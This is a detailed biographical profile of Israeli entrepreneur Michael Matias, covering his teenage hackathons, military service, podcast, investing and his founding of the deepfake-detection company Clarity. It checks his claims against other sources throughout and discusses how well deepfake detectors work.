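# Michael Matias, co-founder of the deepfake-detection company Clarity

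## Schooling, teenage ventures and military service

Michael Matias is an Israeli entrepreneur who co-founded Clarity, a company that detects deepfakes. A deepfake is video, audio or an image made or altered with AI so that a person seems to say or do something they did not. Matias started Clarity in 2022 with Natalie Fridman and Gil Avriel, according to IT Brew's *CEO of deepfake detector startup talks AI and disinformation* (2024). In August 2026, the payroll company Deel announced that it was buying the firm. Before founding Clarity, Matias ran coding contests for teenagers, served as an officer in Israeli military intelligence and studied computer science at Stanford. Most public information about his early years comes from Matias himself, through interviews and short biographies, and the few outside witnesses sometimes give smaller numbers than he does.

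### School and first jobs

The fullest account of his school years is ISRAEL21c's *Every teen should run a startup*, a friendly profile from spring 2015, when he was 19. After three years of primary school in California, he went to the Walworth Barbour American International School in Even Yehuda, north of Tel Aviv. He captained the robotics, tennis and Model UN teams and graduated as valedictorian in 2014. As a fifth-grader, he spoke at the 140 Characters Conference in Tel Aviv about growing up surrounded by technology, and as a teenager he spoke twice at the New York edition.

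In the summer of 2012, Matias attended Stanford's programme for gifted pupils, and the following summer he attended an entrepreneurship programme at MIT. In the summer of 2013 he also joined a team at Google in Tel Aviv, where his father, Yossi Matias, headed the company's Israeli research and development centre. The team was working on a search feature for students that would compute geometric formulas with 3D models and guide them through solving equations. ISRAEL21c does not specify which part he worked on.

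After graduating, he spent eight months in Silicon Valley as an intern with the behavioural economist Dan Ariely, at what ISRAEL21c called "Google's Irrational Labs". Irrational Labs was never a Google department. It is a separate company that designs products around research on how people make choices. Kristen Berman founded it in 2013, according to Irrational Labs' *Our Team*, and Mind the Product's *Kristen Berman* names Ariely as her co-founder. Berman was also on the founding team of a behavioural economics group inside Google, which is probably the source of the confusion. Matias may have worked with that group, or on a Google project for Irrational Labs.

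### AnyMeal and the case for teenage founders

By then he had already founded a start-up, AnyMeal, with a fellow participant in the 2013 MIT programme. They wanted to make restaurants easier for people who were vegan, avoided gluten or had other dietary restrictions, he recalled in *Time to launch* (2020), an interview with Hillel, the Jewish student organisation he joined at Stanford after the programme. The fellow participant was Drew Bent, who is listed as co-founder in *AnyMeal*, an entry in startupim's database of start-ups.

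AnyMeal let users search for individual dishes they could safely order. Restaurant managers and chefs supplied dietary details for each dish, and other diners could add to them. The company had an address in Tel Aviv, offered an iPhone app and aimed at the American market. An app like this is useful only where enough restaurants have filled in their menus, and getting them to do that is a lot of work for a very small team. startupim dates the company to June 2013 and lists it as inactive from October 2014, with no more than ten staff and no recorded funding. Neither startupim nor Matias gives a number of users, so it's hard to tell whether AnyMeal failed or its founders moved on.

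Matias drew on the experience in "Why Every Teen Should Run a Startup", a talk he gave in Palo Alto at a TEDx event (a local conference licensed by the TED organisation). ISRAEL21c describes the talk as an account of co-founding AnyMeal, so he was generalising from one case to all teenagers. He told Hillel that the lessons of these early ventures "went far beyond tech", and that he had grown more confident at pitching ideas and motivating a team. He told ISRAEL21c that his motto was to follow a cool idea as soon as you have one. By this reasoning, a teenager should run a company for the practice, even if it is as short-lived as AnyMeal.

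It is harder to conclude that the same advice would help every teenager. Matias had met his co-founder at a summer programme at MIT, and he said in the same ISRAEL21c profile that "your environment is what makes you what you are". If so, much of the benefit may have come from his surroundings, and a teenager without them would benefit less from the advice. One founder's story also leaves out people who tried the same thing and gained nothing. His next project did address the problem of access. He told Hillel that he wanted to bridge the gap between young people who have entrepreneurial opportunities and those who don't.

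### Hacking Generation Y

That project was Hacking Generation Y, or HackGenY, a hackathon for high-school students. A hackathon is a contest, usually one or two days long, in which teams build a working program. During his internship, Matias founded HackGenY with Yonatan Oren, a Californian teenager, and organised the first event in two months. It took place on 24 and 25 January 2015 in Redwood City, California, so the work must have begun around November 2014, about when AnyMeal went quiet.

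Matias told ISRAEL21c that 1,200 people applied, and the profile gives 450 as the number admitted, a little over a third. The application figure comes only from Matias, but a source outside the organising team supports the attendance figure. Harshita Gupta, a participant, reported over 450 students aged 14 to 18, in 86 teams, in *MSJ Ideas Stand Out at Hack Gen Y*, an article for the student newspaper of Mission San Jose High School in nearby Fremont. Gupta was writing about schoolmates' prizes and so was not the most critical observer, but had no stake in the organisers' numbers.

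In a second article, in *Hackathon Series #3*, Gupta counted only 20 participants from abroad, less than one in twenty, although Matias had described bringing together "top high school minds from across the world". Gupta also noted that over half of those present were at their first hackathon. The event was therefore largely American and for beginners, which arguably suits the aim of widening access better than an event for top students would have. Matias complained that hackathons almost completely ignored people of school age, yet two weeks later another contest for high-school students, HS Hacks II, was expecting 1,200 of them in San Jose.

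Sponsors paid for the event. Matias named Google, the video-calling company Tango and MIT Launch, a summer entrepreneurship programme, along with 30 others, and said that sponsors also covered air fares. Devpost's *Welcome to Hacking Generation Y!*, the event's entry on a hackathon site, advertised $74,700 in prizes, and All Hackathons' *Hacking Generation Y* repeated that total. Little of what Devpost itemised was cash. Parse, a service for app developers, offered $5,000 of credit to the winning team and $500 to every team that used it. Praxis, a gap-year programme, offered $6,000 in scholarships to its own programme. Couchbase, a database company, promised $1,000 in cash. In return, the sponsors got several hundred young programmers trying out their products for a weekend.

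The weekend opened with more than 15 speakers. Beginners could take workshops in web, app and game design, while others tried machine learning or borrowed smartwatches and headbands that measure brain activity. Gupta met mentors from the Thiel Foundation, which pays students to leave school and work on their own ideas, and from Make School, a gap-year programme in programming. The mentors argued, much as Matias did in his TEDx talk, that people learn more by making things than by studying theory. Devpost and All Hackathons report that teams had 30 hours to build. ISRAEL21c and Gupta put it at 36, which is probably the length of the whole event, including speeches and judging.

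Each team then submitted a description, a link to its product and a video demonstration. Devpost lists sixteen judges, three of them from Google and others from sponsors such as Couchbase, and four criteria:

- originality, meaning at least a fresh approach to an old problem
- usefulness to the people the product was for
- technical difficulty
- design, which included whether the thing actually worked

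Eight teams reached the final. The runner-up, Transponder, was a safety app that texted its user every half hour and, if the user did not reply in time, sent the phone's last known location to emergency contacts and the police. It still worked if the battery died or someone stole the phone. Another finalist, GPSMe, linked a panic button on a can of pepper spray to a call to the police. Make School's founder, Jeremy Rossman, told Gupta that the work was comparable to that at the big university hackathons, though he was there to recruit for his own programme. The event's motto was "Age is only an Int", a pun on "int", the programming data type for whole numbers, and Matias later used it as the title of a book.

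After the Redwood City event, students in Jamaica asked Matias and Oren for one there, and it took place in Kingston on 11 and 12 April 2015. The local organiser was Jadan Johnson, a sixteen-year-old who ran a marketing company. *Teen CEO hosts hacking competition in Jamaica* (Harris, 2015) gave the age range as 13 to 23 and the entry fee as $1,000, presumably in Jamaican dollars, which would have been less than US$10. ISRAEL21c reported 150 participants, but in The Gleaner's *Brilliant youths hack-tivate minds* (2015) Johnson said that turnout had beaten expectations, with "in excess of 52". The local figure is more believable, since only ten teams pitched to the judges and the two whose members The Gleaner named had four people each. The winners, four students from Jamaica College, had built an app that helped pupils choose a career by finding them internships.

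Matias led the Israeli event at his old school on 12 and 13 June 2015, although he had already joined the army. Hacking Generation Y named four co-organisers beside him, including Iddo Gino, who raised money and, by Matias's account, turned four half-working electrical outlets into 500 working ones. Entry was free and open to soldiers and university students as well as teenagers. Teams had about 27 hours to build. In the first round of judging, which the organisers called "Hunger Games", several judges visited each team at its table. In the second, called "Shark Tank", the best eight teams pitched on stage. The second panel included Dov Moran, the inventor of the DiskOnKey flash drive, Yossi Matias of Google, and Dror Berman, managing partner of Innovation Endeavors, an investment fund where Michael Matias later worked.

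He had planned to link this by live video to a contest in Bangalore on the same days. The Indian event took place two months late, under the name Hackerupt. Hacking Generation Y's website listed four pupils of the International School Bangalore, but not Matias, as the organisers. Two of the four judges came from IBM, and every entrant had to register for the company's cloud platform. Teams could have up to five members and could bring an idea but no finished code. In *Hackerupt, 2015*, a participant called Laneone recalled a twelve-hour contest in August on the theme of education and thought it "too short to get anything done". Laneone's team tried to build a system for quizzing students live during lectures and won nothing.

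HackGenY later worked with companies in Israel. Ziv's *Young Entrepreneurs Gather at eBay Israel's Offices for Hackathon* describes a contest with eBay and the website builder Wix in which 150 people built apps on eBay's software, first for 24 hours at Wix and then over two weeks at eBay's offices. The winners, who received $10,000, were between 19 and 28 years old, so the contest had moved beyond HackGenY's original high-school audience. Ziv, writing for eBay, credited HackGenY with helping more than 500 high-school students, roughly the combined total for the Redwood City and Kingston events. In 2020 Matias told Hillel of 11 hackathons in five countries. Accounts from other people cover five events in four countries, some of them run mostly by local teenagers who had borrowed the idea.

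### Unit 8200

Matias entered the army in spring 2015, two days after his interview with ISRAEL21c. He served in Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals-intelligence and cyber unit, which a 2024 ISRAEL21c profile compares to the US National Security Agency. Many Unit 8200 veterans go on to found technology companies.

Accounts of how long he served vary. According to the 2015 profile, he was to serve four and a half years, and in 2020 Matias told Hillel that he had served "over four years". Some accounts give five years, which is too long because he was about to begin his second year at Stanford in August 2020 and so must have started there in autumn 2019. He left as a first lieutenant. He commanded teams of about eight soldiers at a time, and told Hillel that the work concerned some of the country's most sensitive security problems, but did not specify them. He first came across AI near the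 end of his service, and said he applied to Stanford because he had grown curious about how to spread such systems around the world responsibly.

The more impressive claims about these years come from biographies written for business audiences. ICON's *Clarity*, a profile on the website of a Silicon Valley network for Israeli founders, describes Matias as a "first-in-class" officer. It credits him with a 2019 award for excellence in cyber work and with setting up two AI teams that later won the National Defense Prize. It does not specify which class he came first in or who gave the award. Hillel's interview, from the year after he left the military, opens with his achievements, including his rank and his appearance on two Forbes Israel lists. The introduction mentions none of the honours in ICON's profile, though it is short and could easily have left them out.

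The prize would be hard to verify in any case, because the Israel Defense Prize, presumably the one ICON means, often goes to secret work. Israel Hayom's *4 classified projects awarded Israel Defense Prize* (2021) reported that Unit 8200 was among that year's winners, for a project that the Defense Ministry praised for exceptional "intelligence accessibility". The ministry's description mentioned neither AI nor any member of the team, so it shows that the unit has won such prizes but doesn't connect Matias to one. The timing is also a bit tight. If he first encountered AI only towards the end of his service, he must have founded both teams shortly before he left. That is possible for an officer in a unit that forms small teams quickly, but no independent source confirms it.

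Matias told ISRAEL21c in 2024 that soldiers in the army had to be fast, efficient and adaptable, and that "no day was like the day before". He left the army confident that he could solve technical problems he had never seen, and when he started Clarity he wanted to bring in army friends and colleagues who had learned to work the same way.

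## Stanford, the interview show, the book and investing

Matias arrived at Stanford in the autumn of 2019, aged 23. Most of his classmates were 18 or 19, "like the kids I was commanding yesterday", he told Hillel. He studied for a Bachelor of Science in computer science, according to CTech (2020), the English-language edition of the Israeli business daily Calcalist. Biographies often say he "studied AI", which seems to have been his main interest within that degree.

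His graduation date is less certain. *Michael Matias*, an entry in the French financial database Zonebourse, gives 2023, which fits a four-year degree begun in 2019. But Zonebourse's dates are imprecise, and the entry lists him as working for Calcalist from January 2020, before his interview show existed. *Building the Immune System for the Internet*, an unsigned web profile from YesPress, gives 2022, but it also gives his age in 2013 as 15, when he was about 17. If 2023 is right, Matias was still a student when he founded Clarity.

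While studying, he worked for Hippo, a home insurer in Palo Alto, from 2020 to June 2021, according to Zonebourse. *Michael Matias*, a directory entry from the investment firm NFX, gives his title as full stack engineer and data scientist. (A full stack engineer works on both the part of a program that users see and the servers behind it.) In the summer of 2020 most of the staff were at home because of the pandemic. Matias told Hillel that he and the chief executive, Assaf Wand, had the office to themselves and talked over lunch every day about the company's troubles and plans.

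ICON goes further and says he "led AI teams" at Hippo. The same words appear in *Clarity Honored by Goldman Sachs for Entrepreneurship*, an announcement with biographies of Clarity's founders, so this is one claim that was copied. Hillel and CTech, writing while he worked at Hippo, called him a software engineer. In *Tech Leaders*, a friendly blog interview, the marketer Omri Hurwitz wrote that he "was an engineer" there. The claim that he led teams appears only after he had his own company to promote, though Hippo may well have let a former officer run a project.

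### 20 Minute Leaders

Before the pandemic, Matias took Ubers around Palo Alto between classes and work to have coffee with entrepreneurs and investors. In March 2020 the campus closed and the meetings stopped. He told CTech that he tried Zoom instead and found that busy people would readily give a student 20 or 30 minutes. He explained in ISRAEL21c's *Young entrepreneur's video series shows what makes leaders tick* that bringing a large camera to a coffee meeting would have been awkward, but recording a Zoom call took one click. In April he began sharing the recordings, which he initially intended for friends from Stanford and Unit 8200.

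Matias called the show 20 Minute Leaders. He asked guests less about their business models than about how they grew up, what they studied, what they feared and where they had failed. He ended each interview by asking which three words the guest would use to describe themselves. "Passionate" and "curious" came up most, and he concluded that entrepreneurship requires both.

That doesn't follow, because he was interviewing people who had already succeeded, and founders whose companies had collapsed might have picked the same two words. Most people would also rather call themselves curious than lucky or stubborn when a friendly interviewer is recording. The answers do show how his guests liked to present themselves, which was useful for him to know because he would soon be asking people like them for money.

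Matias also told ISRAEL21c that he tried to choose guests of different sexes and ethnic backgrounds, because over 90 per cent of Silicon Valley executives were white men. Four of the first ten interviews that CTech published were with women. About seven of the show's 30 guests in late November and December 2021 were women, a lower proportion.

CTech launched its version on 31 December 2020 with those ten interviews, and by spring was publishing three a week, each with a short introduction. Its *20-Minute Leaders* archive has roughly 275 items. ICON credits Matias with fewer, "150+ articles" in an Israeli financial newspaper, though most of these articles are interviews.

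The number of episodes is hard to establish because Matias recorded much faster than he published. He told Hillel that he had recorded 170 and released 80 by late August 2020, but later in the same conversation he spoke of "more than 200". ISRAEL21c then reported that 250 episodes were available. An episode posted on 24 September was only number 144, so the 250 may have included unreleased ones. CTech's mention of "hundreds of hours" of interviews can't be right, since even 200 hours would take 600 conversations of 20 minutes.

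Later episode lists are more reliable. *20MinuteLeaders* had reached episode 681 by 19 December 2021 (Matias, 2021). According to Matias's later list in *20MinuteLeaders*, he released episode 1,090 on 20 May 2024, when the podcast was called *The Matias Experiment*, and episode 1,167 on 3 December 2025. He was therefore releasing more than one episode a day until the end of 2021, about 14 a month until May 2024, and about four a month after that. Running Clarity probably explains the slowdown.

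The company also changed what the show was about. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, Matias devoted about twenty episodes to Israeli wartime efforts, including one on Cyabra, a company that tracks disinformation. In the summer of 2025 he began a series called "The Human Zero Day". A zero-day is a software flaw that attackers can exploit before the maker has had time to fix it. The title applies the idea to people, whom fraudsters can trick into giving up access or money however well the machines are protected. Security specialists call this social engineering.

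According to his list in *20MinuteLeaders*, Matias released five of these episodes between 19 and 30 July, including one with John Sohrawardi on how people and AI can work together to detect deepfakes. In August he interviewed Benjamin Corll, a security specialist with decades of experience, who said that every breach traces back to people and that AI was making old frauds, such as business email impersonation, easier to carry out.

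Another guest, Shirin Anlen of the human rights organisation WITNESS, warned of "reality apathy", in which people faced with so much fakery stop trying to work out what is true, and leaders can dismiss real evidence against them as AI. She wanted usable detection tools, which Clarity sells, but argued that no single tool would be enough without shared standards, privacy-protecting records of where media came from, and better public education.

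The Human Zero Day was only a series within the podcast, although YesPress reports that Matias gave the whole show that name. In September 2025 Matias signed several sets of episode notes as "CEO of Clarity" and worked the company's products into them. One guest that month was Yair Kuznitsov, chief executive of Anecdotes, a compliance software company that Matias lists among his own investments. The episode notes praise Kuznitsov's approach but don't mention the investment. The show never turned entirely into marketing for Clarity. By November its guests included a fitness coach and a mentalist, and episode 1,167 was about a gummy for hangovers. The show didn't stick to 20 minutes either, and some of the 2025 conversations lasted over an hour.

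### "Age Is Only an Int"

Matias published a book in the autumn of 2020, *Age Is Only an Int: Lessons I Learned as a Young Entrepreneur*. He took the title from his hackathon's motto, a programming joke that someone's age is just a value stored in a program and doesn't limit what they can do.

The book has 14 short stories about Matias's successes and difficulties. According to YesPress, they cover starting a company at school, army life, the performing arts and being bullied as a child. He added advice from other people, including some guests on the show. Among the contributors are Dov Moran, the inventor of the flash drive, and Nathalie Landesman, a programme director at Hillel at Stanford. YesPress puts the number of contributors at over 100.

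Matias told Hillel that the lessons were about "empathy, ethics, leadership and camaraderie" as well as business. He described the book as a letter to his future self, who would have to ask whether he had kept his values. He had vowed to use technology and other people's data responsibly. He said he didn't care whether he made $1 billion or $10,000, so long as he was a mensch (Yiddish for a decent person).

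As advice to teenagers, the book has the same weakness as his TEDx talk. The contributors do little to fix it, because things mostly worked out for them too. The book may be more useful as a record of the standards Matias wanted to be held to, two years before he started Clarity, which asks customers to trust its judgement of what is real.

### From associate to angel investor

Matias also began investing while he was interviewing investors. He first joined J-Ventures, a venture capital fund in Palo Alto that calls itself a "capitalist kibbutz" because its investors also help find, vet and advise companies. Matias told Hillel that the fund brought him into contact with more than 150 Jewish Americans and Israelis, including a former finance chief of Ford Mobility.

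Matias was a senior associate at J-Ventures from 2020 to 2021 and a venture partner from 2021 to 2022, according to *Michael Matias*, a copy of his LinkedIn profile. A senior associate researches possible investments for the partners, who usually make the decisions. A venture partner is typically a part-time affiliate who brings in deals. Hurwitz introduced him as "Partner, J-Ventures", which suggests a more senior job, though the biography in the same article gives the right title.

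Matias was the founding principal investor at Secret Chord Ventures, an Israeli fund for early-stage companies, in 2021 and 2022. He writes that he led the work of finding and vetting companies with his partner Omri Krigel. He then became a venture partner, and the fund invested in Clarity.

In 2022 and 2023 Matias was a venture fellow at Innovation Endeavors, which Dror Berman founded with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. He researched natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, tried out ideas for a company, and founded Clarity there. Such a fellowship gives a would-be founder time and contacts, and doesn't normally involve choosing the fund's investments. Even so, ICON puts him on the fund's "investment team", a CTech item produced with the bank programme Poalim Tech in October 2023 called him "a well-known investor" from the firm, and YesPress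 called him a partner. His own profile describes a more modest role and is more believable.

He also invested outside these funds. In 2020 Matias and his father founded Matias Ventures, a family office (a firm that manages one family's money), according to Startupim's *Matias Ventures*. femtech.health's *Matias Ventures Investor* lists both men as the firm's leaders. Strictly speaking, angel investors put their own money into very young companies, so some of what his biographies call his angel investments may be joint family investments.

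ICON and Clarity's announcement both give "more than 70" of these investments, and YesPress gives more than 80. The databases record far fewer. NFX lists 15, and Unicorn Nest lists 13 by *Matias Ventures*, in 11 companies and none as lead investor. But the databases are clearly incomplete, since announcements of funding rounds often leave out small investors, and Startupim lists no deals for Matias Ventures. Matias names 27 companies on his own profile. Other companies have since bought three of them, Oxeye, Flow Security and Entitle. Seventy is possible, but the number depends on claims by Matias and his company.

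Outside sources give some support for a few of the 27 names. Zonebourse records him as an investor in the drone company Flytrex in 2020. Fundable's *Secret Chord Ventures* lists daily.dev, a news service for programmers, and the cloud security company Tamnoon in that fund's portfolio. This shows that his employer invested in them, but not whether he did so personally. He may have, since PipeSeed's *Secret Chord Ventures* counts two companies that both the fund and Matias Ventures invested in.

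### Contacts who reappeared at Clarity

The clearest connection between these years and Clarity is that startupim lists two of Matias's former employers, Secret Chord and J-Ventures, among the company's investors. The list doesn't include Innovation Endeavors, where he founded Clarity.

Several guests from the show reappeared too. CTech's *20-Minute Leaders* published his interview with Larry Diamond, a Stanford scholar of democracy, on 29 March 2021. Diamond talked about the need "to check and verify the information we're getting", which is close to what Clarity would later sell. Less than a week later came Slavik Markovich, co-founder of the security company Demisto. startupim lists Markovich as an investor in Clarity, and CTech's *Clarity raises $16 million in Seed funding to defend against deepfakes* names Diamond in a group of more than 70 angel investors and advisers. (These are people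 who backed Clarity, and have nothing to do with the 70 companies Matias says he invested in.)

Shay David, co-founder of the video company Kaltura, appeared on the show in November 2021. Kaltura later became a partner of Clarity, and David gave a supportive quote for the funding announcement that FF News carried. Yasmin Lukatz, ICON's executive director, was a guest in early 2021, and Clarity later joined one of ICON's founder programmes.

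The evidence that the show built the company's investor list is mostly a matter of dates. Matias interviewed more than 1,000 people, a large share of them Israeli founders and investors, so he was bound to meet some of them again. He could also have met Diamond on campus, and Markovich through the small world of Israeli security companies. Berman appeared on the show in December 2021, shortly before Matias's fellowship at Berman's fund, but he had judged Matias's hackathon six years before that interview.

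The show gave Matias a reason to spend 20 minutes with almost anyone in the industry, and to get back in touch later. Moran judged the hackathon, contributed to the book, and appeared on CTech in 2021 and again during the war. Matias already had a connection to CyberArk, an identity security company, when he interviewed its head of AI, Avihay Nathan, in September 2025, because its chairman, Udi Mokady, had invested in Clarity.

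## Founding Clarity and detecting faked media

Matias says in ISRAEL21c's 2024 profile, *AI startup fights the dangerous scourge of deepfakes on the web*, that he stopped everything, including his studies, to work on deepfakes a month before ChatGPT's public launch, which puts the decision in late October 2022. The profile also dates his Stanford degree to August 2023, which supports the later of the two years other sources give for it. Startupim dates Clarity's founding to September 2022 and lists a fourth co-founder, Ziv Isaiah, as chief technology officer, but the company's funding announcement names only three founders.

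Matias became chief executive. Natalie Fridman, the chief technology officer, had the research background that he lacked. According to the funding announcement, she had a PhD in AI and collective intelligence (the study of how many separate agents can solve a problem together), had published over 25 papers and had run research and development at ImageSat International, a satellite imaging company. Her speciality may have shaped the product, which Clarity was calling an "AI Collective Intelligence Engine" by October 2023. Gil Avriel, who took charge of strategy and operations, had spent 14 years as a legal adviser at Israel's National Security Council, which was presumably useful because Clarity wanted the Israeli government as a customer.

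In his autumn 2023 interview with CTech, Matias gave two reasons for starting Clarity. The first was a story he heard at Stanford from a professor who had been US ambassador to Russia. As Matias tells it, a deepfake had deceived the professor during what was supposed to be a Zoom call with Ukraine.

The professor is evidently Michael McFaul, who told the Hoover Institution, the Stanford research centre where he is a senior fellow, that he had been impersonated rather than deceived. In September 2022 Andriy Yermak, the head of Ukraine's presidential office, joined a video call with someone who had McFaul's face and voice. Yermak grew suspicious when the impersonator asked about divisions within the Biden administration, and rang the real McFaul to check. The impersonator tried four or five other calls and got through to the foreign minister, Dmytro Kuleba, who confirmed that Ukraine had bombed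 the bridge linking Crimea to Russia. Russian media later broadcast the audio. McFaul also warned the public about "a new Russian weapon of war" in a September 2022 tweet, which the South China Morning Post quotes.

The true version arguably makes a stronger case for deepfake detectors than the one Matias told. Yermak caught the fake because of an odd question, not anything he saw, and Kuleba apparently didn't catch it at all.

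His second reason was what he saw of AI and cybersecurity during his fellowship at Innovation Endeavors. He told ISRAEL21c that he asked companies, governments and universities how they would deal with deepfakes, and concluded that they were moving much more slowly than the people making deepfakes. He says this came after the McFaul story, but the fake calls began in September and he had committed himself by the end of October, so the two must have roughly overlapped. Clarity's first target was election campaigns. When Matias showed deepfakes to Larry Diamond, the Stanford democracy scholar who later invested, Diamond called them "a billion-dollar assault on democracy".

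### How the detector works

Matias has described the system in several interviews, but without much engineering detail. A customer sends a file through an app or an API, which lets the customer's own software submit files automatically. For live calls, Clarity plugs into Zoom, Microsoft Teams or Google Meet.

The system separates the pictures from the sound and passes both to dozens of "very small, fine-tuned neural networks", as Matias described them to IT Brew. A neural network is a program that learns patterns from examples, and fine-tuning means training it further on examples of one kind. Some networks examine facial features such as the lips, nose, ears and eyes. Others check the voice for anomalies or look for traces of the method used to make the fake.

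The system then has to combine dozens of results into one answer. Walt (2023) reports in the Fortune article *Deepfakes are another front in the Israel-Hamas war* that Clarity places a video on a scale of certainty from green to red, shown on the customer's dashboard, rather than certifying it as true or fake. Matias told ISRAEL21c that the models also look for the particular frame or snippet of sound that shows the anomaly.

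In these interviews he doesn't explain how Clarity weighs the networks against one another, which affects how many false alarms it raises and how many fakes it misses. Suppose 30 networks each wrongly flag 1% of genuine videos, and their mistakes are unrelated. If a single flag triggers an alert, about 26% of genuine videos will trigger one. If most of the networks must agree, false alarms will almost vanish, but a fake with a convincing face and a slightly wrong voice may get through.

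Finally, the customer gets the result. During a live call, participants see a warning. A publisher can take a video down or label it as AI-generated. Matias told Walt that some videos are not clear-cut and need human judgement.

### Viruses, vaccines and watermarks

Matias compares deepfakes to viruses because people copy and alter each new method of faking, soon producing many strains. He told Fox News that the answer is therefore "not one vaccine" but many models that keep changing. Clarity creates a separate model for each deepfake it finds, according to ISRAEL21c, and small models are quick to update. Matias said retraining a system with 600 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) would be too slow.

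He says this speed sets Clarity apart. But *Clarity raises $16M in seed funding to defend against deepfakes*, published on the website of Clarity investor Walden Catalyst, includes a journalist's admission that it was difficult to distinguish the company's products from its rivals'. Those rivals also used several AI models to look for patterns in video, images and sound.

The comparison with viruses captures a real problem. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) explains that a fake's statistical fingerprint depends on whether it came from an older generator that produces a whole face, a newer diffusion model that builds a picture out of random noise, or a tool that swaps a face into a real photograph. A detector that has learned to recognize one fingerprint may miss another.

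*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured this with videos that people had shared online. Two open-source detectors were on average 21.3% less accurate on videos that seemed to come from diffusion models than on other videos. After further training on a sample that included diffusion videos, the gap narrowed to 5.4%. So Matias has good reason to care about fast updates. But somebody has to find and correctly label the first examples of a new method before a detector can learn from them, and the detector is likely to be weakest until then. A forger could also run a fake through a commercial detector and keep adjusting it until it passes, which no biological virus can do.

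Clarity also offers watermarking, which embeds a signal in a media file so that software can check the file's origin or status later. A news organisation could mark its own footage as genuine, or mark a file as fake once Clarity has examined it, so that nobody would need to repeat the analysis. Watermarking avoids the problem of unfamiliar fakes, but it works only for marked files and can't show whether a caption is true. Biometric Update's *VCs like Clarity’s approach to deepfake detection, but there are alternatives* gives the example of war footage that is genuine, and could carry a valid watermark, but comes from a different war.

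### After 7 October 2023

On the morning of the Hamas attack, Matias called an emergency meeting of Clarity's team. He told Fox News that the company had been preparing for the 2024 elections and now had to get unfinished products ready in days. International news organisations began emailing Clarity videos and photographs to check, and the company worked with Israeli intelligence agencies on footage from the field, including hostage videos. It let journalists use its tools for free.

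Few details of this work are public. Matias declined to let Walt name his media clients. The only named partner is Kaltura, a video company that worked with Clarity to authenticate footage and testimonies from 7 October. The only specific case is a video in which the leader of Hezbollah appeared to condemn the attack. Matias described the video as clearly a deepfake. In an interview with The Times of Israel, which appears in the Atlanta Jewish Times as *These Israelis are Fighting Hamas on the War’s Emerging ‘Deepfake’ Cyberfront*, he also said that Hamas and its supporters had used deepfakes, but he gave no examples, citing security. It's therefore impossible to work out how many fakes Clarity caught or missed.

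Matias told CTech that CBS's chief executive had found 90% of the media reports the network received "non-credible", and Matias blamed deepfakes and widespread misinformation. He was referring to remarks by Wendy McMahon, the head of CBS News, at a conference on 12 October 2023. According to Axios (2023), she said that CBS had sifted through more than 1,000 videos of the war and that only 10% were usable.

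A newsroom may reject a genuine video as unusable because it is blurred, too gruesome, a duplicate or impossible to date. According to The Desk's *CBS News head says videos from Gaza unreliable* (2023), McMahon said that there were "many reasons" for the rejections and that only some involved misinformation. She also warned of a future influx of deepfakes. The Times of Israel wrote that some of the 900 rejected videos were deepfakes, and in 2024 ISRAEL21c reported that all of them were either deepfakes or footage from other conflicts. McMahon gave no figure for deepfakes in either published account of her remarks.

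Research on the war's false images points to a different main problem, which is real footage presented misleadingly. A week after McMahon spoke, Poynter (2023), a journalism institute that runs a fact-checking site, reported that the vast majority of debunked images and videos were real footage from other places or earlier years. Hameleers (2025), in *The visual nature of information warfare*, studied false visual stories about Ukraine and Gaza from several international fact-checking databases and also found mainly existing footage in a misleading context. One set of videos with more than 300,000 views was said to show Israel bombing Gaza but came from a Russian attack on Ukraine. Fact-checkers choose what to check, so their databases aren't a random sample of what people saw.

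Counts from social media show a similar pattern. On X, formerly Twitter, volunteers can attach corrections called Community Notes to misleading posts. AI-generated media made up only 1% of the posts flagged this way between ChatGPT's launch and 2024, according to research reported by Government Technology. In *Gaza, one year on*, Kivi and Kristensen (2024) counted 782 false narratives in the war's first year, 678 of which relied on edited, faked or misattributed images and video. Their summary lists AI as one of six techniques but doesn't give its share.

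A deepfake detector doesn't help much with most of this material. Even a perfect one would find no AI in the video of the Russian bombing and place it at the green end of the scale. A hurried editor might then take green to mean that the video really showed Gaza. The opposite mistake also happened. Poynter describes a Community Note that labeled a real, graphic photograph from the war as AI-generated.

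Matias's description of 2023 was a few years premature. Brookings' *Generative AI as a weapon of war in Iran*, published in 2026, found that notes mentioning AI had risen from 1.5% of all notes around the 2024 US election to between 7% and 8%. The notes reflect suspicions, some of them wrong, and old footage still circulated widely in the Iran war. But deepfake detection is now relevant to far more of what people see in wartime than it was when CBS was sorting its videos.

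### The seed round and a forecast

In February 2024 Clarity announced a $16 million seed round. Walden Catalyst Ventures and Bessemer Venture Partners led it, and Secret Chord Ventures, Ascend Ventures and Flying Fish Partners also took part. Chris Marlin, a former head of strategy at CNN, was among the angel investors. Clarity had about 15 employees and planned to double its staff, continue its research and expand in the United States.

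CTech calls Secret Chord the "first-check investor", meaning that it invested at the very start. Matias had worked there and, by his own account, became one of its venture partners. Funds often back people they know, and the sources don't indicate whether he had any part in the decision. Still, Secret Chord's investment is better evidence of its confidence in Matias than of an outsider's confidence in the technology. The two lead investors' backing is better evidence of outside confidence, though they were betting on a market as well as a product. Biometric Update noted at the time that investors were funding deepfake detection even though it was rare to meet anyone who had witnessed an attack.

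Clarity sold subscriptions and pay-as-you-go plans, and had begun to expand from publishers and governments to identity verification companies and other large businesses. A week after the announcement, Matias told IT Brew that within a year "practically every IT team" would have a tool like Clarity's, and that there was "no way around it". He also said that Clarity's product for video calls was being introduced in "a few different organizations".

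Deepfake detection almost certainly didn't spread from a few organisations to practically all of them in a year, which would be extraordinary for any security product. A survey of IT departments would be the proper test, but in July 2026, well over two years later, Deshmukh and colleagues still described commercial deepfake detection as an emerging industry with little public documentation. That description is hard to reconcile with every IT team already having such a tool. Matias also predicted that every American consumer would come across a deepfake about the 2024 election before voting. Nobody can check that for every voter. Brookings concluded that AI content was present in elections around the world that year but did not derail them.

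### How well detectors work

No independent test of Clarity's accuracy appears to be public, and the profiles and announcements from 2023 and 2024 don't include the company's own figure. The performance of similar products is the best available guide.

*Deepfake-Eval-2024*, by Chandra and colleagues, is a useful test because it uses material that had confused real people. Users of social media and TrueMedia.org, a free detection service popular with journalists, flagged each item in 2024 as possibly AI-made. The collection had 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, in 52 languages. A team of seven labelled items real or fake by tracing original sources, consulting fact-checkers and looking for signs of manipulation, and threw out those it couldn't classify.

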